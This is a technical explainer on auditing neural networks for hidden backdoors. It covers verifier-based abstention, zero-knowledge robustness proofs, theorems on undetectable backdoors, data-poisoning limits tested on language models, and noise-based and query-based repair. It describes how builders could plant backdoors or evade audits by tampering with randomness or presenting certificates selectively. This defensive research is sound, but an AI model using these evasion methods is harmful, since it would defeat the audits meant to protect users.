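Let a be the share of inputs on which the system abstains. If a decision by the network is worth u_model on average, and a decision by the fallback is worth u_fallback, the average value per input is

(1 − a) · u_model + a · u_fallback.

Suppose a right decision earns the bank 50 dollars and a wrong one costs it 1,000. An officer's review costs 40 dollars and is always right, so u_fallback is 10 dollars. This example uses the error rates of Liu and colleagues' MNIST network at a threshold of 0.01. Without the check, 1.38 percent of the answers are wrong and the average decision is worth 35.5 dollars. With the check, the system abstains on 4 percent of the inputs and 0.36 percent of the remaining answers are wrong, so u_model is 46.2 dollars.

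An attacker who can force abstention, for example with Lorenz and colleagues' white square, changes a. If the attacker controls a share of the inputs and the system abstains on all of them, the values are:

| Share of inputs from the attacker | a | Average value per input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 44.8 dollars |
| 10% | 0.136 | 41.3 dollars |
| 50% | 0.52 | 27.4 dollars |
| All | 1 | 10 dollars |

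In ordinary use the check is worth about 9 dollars per application. Once a exceeds 0.30, which requires an attacker to supply about 27 percent of the inputs, the bank would earn more by switching the check off. This assumes that the network would have answered the attacker's inputs as accurately as the others. An attacker with a second trigger that gets loans approved would benefit if the bank switched the check off.

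The formula also assumes that the fallback can handle all the inputs sent to it. The officers normally review 400 of the 10,000 applications a day. If 10 percent of the applications come from the attacker, they have to review 1,360, and u_fallback falls as the queue grows. In a vehicle, the fallback may be to stop at the roadside, which is acceptable once but not at every junction. The fallback also should not be another network from the same builder, since it could have the same backdoor.

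The verifier's running time limits where the check is practical. Liu and colleagues' complete verifier took 11 seconds per proof attempt on a network of about 100 neurons, while an incomplete one took about a quarter of a second. Using a graphics processor, Franco and colleagues checked 1,000 images at one radius for a network of 31,360 neurons in about 20 minutes, or 1.2 seconds per image.

Checking an input against a fixed threshold takes one proof attempt. Finding the radius itself takes a series of attempts, eight or nine with Liu and colleagues' settings. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a way to reduce this work. If the verifier has ruled out a combination of active and inactive neurons in a large ball, that combination cannot yield a counterexample in a smaller one, so later attempts can skip it.

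### Proofs about private networks

All this requires the weights, which a supplier may refuse to hand over. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing somebody that a statement is true without revealing why. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, present PANDA, a system that proves local robustness in this way:

1. The builder and the auditor agree on the input x, the radius ε, the sizes of the network's layers and the claim to be proved.
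2. The builder runs CROWN, a verifier that carries linear bounds through the network, and records every intermediate result.
3. The builder publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights and the recorded results. The commitment hides these numbers, but the builder cannot change them afterwards.
4. The builder proves that the recorded results follow from the committed weights by CROWN's rules and that they establish the claim. The auditor checks this proof.

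The builder can search for good linear bounds outside the cryptographic proof, so the proof only has to show that the bounds are valid. For a curved activation function such as tanh, it must show that a straight line stays above or below the curve throughout an interval. It only needs to check four points, the two ends of the interval and the two places where the curve has the same slope as the line. This keeps the proofs small enough for networks with 2.9 million parameters, whereas the earlier system that Zhong and colleagues use for comparison handled about 100.

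These are the average costs for MNIST networks on a single processor core:

| Network | Proving | Checking | Size of proof | CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 neurons, ReLU | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB | 0.0001 s |
| 4 layers of 1,024 neurons, ReLU | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB | 0.44 s |
| 4 layers of 1,024 neurons, tanh | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB | 0.46 s |

Each proof covers one input, so a service that used the larger ReLU network for 10,000 applications a day would keep 26 cores busy around the clock and produce 170 gigabytes of proofs a day. A bank could afford that, but four minutes per decision is too long for a self-driving car.

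The measured implementation uses versions of the cryptographic components that do not hide the weights. Zhong and colleagues estimate that the private versions would multiply the proving time by a small constant. PANDA also rounds the network's numbers to integers, and its proof applies to that rounded network. In the experiments it confirmed every certificate that CROWN had found, but there is no guarantee that rounding never changes the result. According to Zhong and colleagues, the Azkaban system does provide this guarantee, but its proofs are slower and larger.

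PANDA makes the input and the radius public. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also hides these, in which the model's owner and the customer jointly compute the bounds on encrypted shares of their data. A run takes between 0.1 and 200 seconds. The security proof assumes that both parties follow the protocol, but an auditor cannot assume this of a malicious builder.

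Even a flawless zero-knowledge proof of local robustness shows only that the model's answer stays the same within ε of one input. The builder can produce such a proof as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one, and the proof doesn't cover triggers that change the input by more than ε or inputs that nobody asked about.

Zhong and colleagues warn that a builder could present certificates selectively. The auditor can prevent this by requiring the builder to commit to a network before the auditor chooses the inputs. If the builder attaches a proof to every answer, all under the same commitment, the customer knows that the committed network gives that answer. If the builder supplies proofs only for a test set, it could commit to one network and run another. An auditor who accepts proofs in place of the weights cannot run the patch checks or the global verifiers, which need the weights.

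## What inspection of a finished network cannot settle

For some kinds of network, an auditor who has the weights and runs every check described so far still cannot tell whether the builder planted a backdoor. Two theoretical results show this, and the earlier one seems at first to contradict the guarantee that certificates give.

### Two undetectability results

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a builder can plant backdoors that no efficient test can find. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. The assumption depends on the network and on what the tester can see:

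| Network | What the tester sees | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist |
| One hidden layer of random cosine features | All weights and the training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| One hidden layer of random ReLU features | All weights and the training data | The planted clique problem is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The lattice problems underlie encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The planted clique problem is to find a fully connected group of points hidden in a random graph. In the two random-feature networks, the hidden layer keeps its random starting weights, and training adjusts only the output layer.

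*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that the builder of a certain class of deep networks can plant a backdoor that barely changes the statistical distribution of the weights. Given any input, the builder can use the backdoor to find a distant input with nearly the same output. The first layer of these networks is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m. The later layers have Lipschitz bounds in both directions, so they can neither stretch nor shrink distances by more than stated factors. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. The backdoor is undetectable even with unlimited computing power, and proving this requires no cryptographic assumption. Only the proof that nobody else can find such pairs of inputs relies on the hardness of lattice problems.

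"Undetectable" allows a small margin. When networks compress n inputs to m numbers, the best possible test flags backdoored networks more often than clean ones, by a difference in probability of roughly √(m/n), and a simple test comes close to this. With 10,000 inputs compressed to 100 numbers, the difference is about 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The network in the demonstration by Bogdanov and colleagues turned 784-pixel pictures of clothing into 256 numbers. This makes √(m/n) 0.57, so the theorem guarantees very little at that size.

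The proof also does not cover ordinary classifiers, because their last layer compresses again, to one score per label. The builder's pairs would still get nearly equal scores, but there is no longer a proof that nobody else can find such pairs.

### Why certificates survive the first result

Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a significant roadblock to certifying robustness. If a training procedure produces networks with no adversarial examples, an undetectable backdoor for that procedure produces a network in which every input has an adversarial example. No efficient test can tell the two kinds of network apart. But a certificate with radius ε rules out even cryptographic triggers within ε of the certified input.

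Both statements are true. Take an efficient, sound verifier and an input x on which a trigger no larger than ε activates the backdoor. Let p be the probability that the verifier certifies x on an honest network from this training procedure, and let q be the probability that it certifies x on a backdoored network.

- Because the verifier is sound, q = 0. Any certificate at x would be false.
- Because the backdoor is undetectable, p and q are almost equal. Running the verifier is itself an efficient test, so a noticeable difference would give the backdoor away.
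- Therefore p is almost zero.

A backdoor inside the ball can be undetectable only if efficient verifiers also fail on honest networks of the same kind. If a verifier certified x on even one honest network in a hundred, its certificates would distinguish honest networks from backdoored ones more often than the definition of undetectability allows. In the imagined case, the honest network is robust, but no efficient verifier can prove it. The verifier also almost never finds a counterexample in the backdoored network, since that would reveal the difference too, so it returns "undecided" for both.

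The cosine networks lack certificates for a simpler reason. Bogdanov and colleagues report that an efficient search without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides. The same search must succeed about as often on honest networks, because otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. The honest networks are therefore not robust to changes of that size, so a sound verifier cannot certify them. Training the output layer for certified robustness does not help, because its certificates cover only small changes in the features, and a small change in the input can change the features greatly.

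The auditor can therefore avoid this part of the problem by insisting on networks that a verifier can handle, such as Lorenz and colleagues' honest digit networks, which had certificates for nearly all clean test images at ε = 0.01. The builder can then combine undetectability with a full set of certificates only by using a larger trigger or exempting the inputs that the auditor is likely to check.

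### Nearly equal outputs

The second result needs a different explanation because its backdoor keeps the output almost the same. Local and global robustness rule out different answers for nearby inputs but allow similar answers for distant ones. A Lipschitz bound also holds, because it only limits how far apart two outputs can be.

The backdoor would violate a requirement of minimum separation:

for all x and x′ with d(x, x′) ≥ r: ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≥ δ,

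where F(x) is the list of output numbers. Checking this property would not expose the builder, though. If every backdoored network violates it, honest networks must violate it almost as often, or the property would distinguish them. Bogdanov and colleagues confirm that honest networks in this class contain such pairs as well. Only the builder knows where one is.

In its basic form, the backdoor changes every input number by one step. On a greyscale image this is one grey level per pixel, which nobody can see, so the auditor would want the output to stay nearly the same. But the builder can take fifty steps in the same direction, which visibly changes the picture, and the output still hardly moves. The result is an invariance-based adversarial example, like the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues.

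Rules based on knowledge of the task can forbid the harmful cases. Suppose the builder's change takes an approved application above the bank's limit of twenty times the applicant's annual income. The score barely moves, so the network still approves the application and breaks the rule. A proof that the network obeys the rule would exclude this, but an honestly trained network of the same class might well break the rule too.

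### Verified training and supplied randomness

If inspection cannot settle the question, the auditor can try to control how the network is trained. Goldwasser and colleagues point to cryptographic proofs of computation, which let the builder show that it ran a specified training algorithm correctly. Checking such a proof takes far less work than training the network.

The bank has to specify the algorithm and the data in advance. It can do this if it is only renting Snoogle's computers. If it hires Snoogle because it doesn't know how to train a loan classifier, it has no specification to check against, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave this case open. They also noted in 2022 that producing the proof takes considerably more work than training.

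A correct proof of training is still not enough, because training begins with random numbers. In the white-box backdoors of both papers, the builder follows the training algorithm faithfully and tampers only with these numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies:

- The auditor supplies the random numbers.
- The builder proves that it drew them properly.
- Several servers generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest.

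The first is easy, since a short seed can generate all the numbers. The builder should commit to the data and the algorithm before it learns the seed, because otherwise it could adapt them to the seed. A fixed seed also stops Snoogle from training fifty networks and delivering the one with the most certificates.

If a network's first layer never changes during training, the bank can guard against these particular backdoors without a proof of training. It generates the first layer itself and checks that the delivered network contains exactly those weights. The builder could still plant something else in the later layers.

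### Builders who can only poison the data

Even with verified training and supplied randomness, the builder can influence the network through any training data it provides. Kaneko (2026) proves a limit on this weaker builder in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. The proof concerns the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and assumes that this rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples.

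A network trained to follow such a rule learns it from labelled examples. An auditor with as many labelled examples from the same source can run the same training procedure and obtain the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the auditor to learn this way, it is also too hard for the builder to install. A secret key does not change this, because it affects the weights only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under one rule, an input was a trigger if the number at a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the auditor's models did so with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. A second rule used a secret weight for every position, which makes it very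 hard to learn. Under this rule, both sets of models stayed at about 50 percent, no better than guessing, although the backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples.

The auditor needs labelled triggers for this, which a bank auditing Snoogle would not have, since only paying customers receive them. Kaneko also tried starting from the model alone, with a program that searches for likely trigger words. When the trigger was a combination of up to eight strings, this gave good enough examples, though the sample usually had to be larger. With ten strings, most runs did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples. The theorem covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also does not apply to a builder who edits the weights, tampers with the randomness or optimises the poisoned inputs against a secret key.

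### Noise at evaluation

An auditor may be unable to remove a backdoor by training the network a little further, and may have to accept the network as it is. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a builder can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged. The auditor would notice that the weights do not move, but the backdoor would still be there.

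Adding noise to the inputs requires no change to the weights. Suppose a network's output h(x) always lies between −1 (reject) and +1 (approve). Instead of h(x), the bank uses the average of h over inputs spread evenly from x − w to x + w. If a customer moves x by t, the two averages cover the same inputs except for a stretch of length t at each end, so they differ by at most

(t + t) / 2w = t/w.

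When the loan amounts are spread up to 1,000 dollars either way, asking for 20,003 dollars instead of 20,000 changes the network's average output by at most 0.003. This limit holds for every network, however the builder made it. The bank can estimate the average from a fixed number of runs and refer an application to an officer when the estimate is close to zero.

Averaging over noise reduces the network's accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the added error is small if the right answers and the distribution of inputs are smooth enough, but it grows with the amount of noise. The bank can measure the loss of accuracy on test data. It also needs an upper limit on the size of the trigger, because a builder who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger that still works despite the noise. The noise needed to stop that trigger may make the network useless.

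*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) adds that a builder can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input without noticeably lowering average accuracy. In the one-dimensional loan network, for example, let the output be +1 for approval and −1 for rejection, with w = 0.1. The average at 0.35, inside the hidden bump, is about −0.7, so the application is correctly rejected. But if the builder has instead moved the threshold from 0.5 to 0.32, the average at 0.42 is +1, so averaging does not correct the wrong approval.

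### Repair without detection

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues query the network at random inputs outside the neighbourhood of the suspicious input, then use the results and what they know about the task to work out the correct answer for that input. The builder can corrupt the network's answers on only a small share of ordinary inputs without spoiling its accuracy, so most of these queries return good answers.

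Suppose the right interest rate falls in a straight line, 10 − 5x percent, and the network gives 2 percent to anyone between 0.34 and 0.35. For a customer at 0.345, the repair works as follows:

1. Draw two random inputs, say 0.8 and 0.9. The network returns 6 and 5.5 percent.
2. Extend the line through these two points to 0.345, which gives 8.275 percent, the right rate.
3. Repeat with other pairs and take the median, so that the few pairs that hit the corrupted strip do not matter.

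When the input has several fields, the two random points must lie on a line with the customer's input, and each must be distributed like an ordinary input. The method does not reveal whether there was a backdoor. It needs no access to the weights, so it also works when the supplier only answers queries.

The network has to be accurate on average, which the auditor can test. The auditor must also know the distribution of inputs and what kind of function gives the right answers, and cannot always test this second condition. The published methods cover these cases, where n is the number of input fields:

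| Right answers are close to | Data needed besides queries | Growth of the network's ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function | None | 20n |
| A linear function plus harmless random noise | Labelled examples | About n^0.9 |
| A polynomial of degree d | None | About (n·d²)^d |
| A yes/no function such as a shallow decision tree | Labelled examples | A constant factor |

The errors grow because the method extends a line far beyond the points that determine it. In the interest rate example, errors of 0.01 at 0.8 and 0.9 can become an error of 0.1 at 0.345. In the basic linear method, the builder can choose where the repaired answer falls within the permitted error. The version for random noise removes any systematic bias.

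The first three methods assume that inputs are spread evenly over a region without dents or holes. The last assumes that every combination of yes/no fields is equally likely. Loan applications satisfy neither condition. The first three methods repair one answer at a time, while the last rebuilds the whole model.

Repair is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model. With five input fields, a bank that knows the right rates are linear can fit its own linear model from a modest number of examples and doesn't need Snoogle's network. With 784 fields, fitting takes more data, but the basic repair can multiply the network's ordinary errors by up to 15,680.
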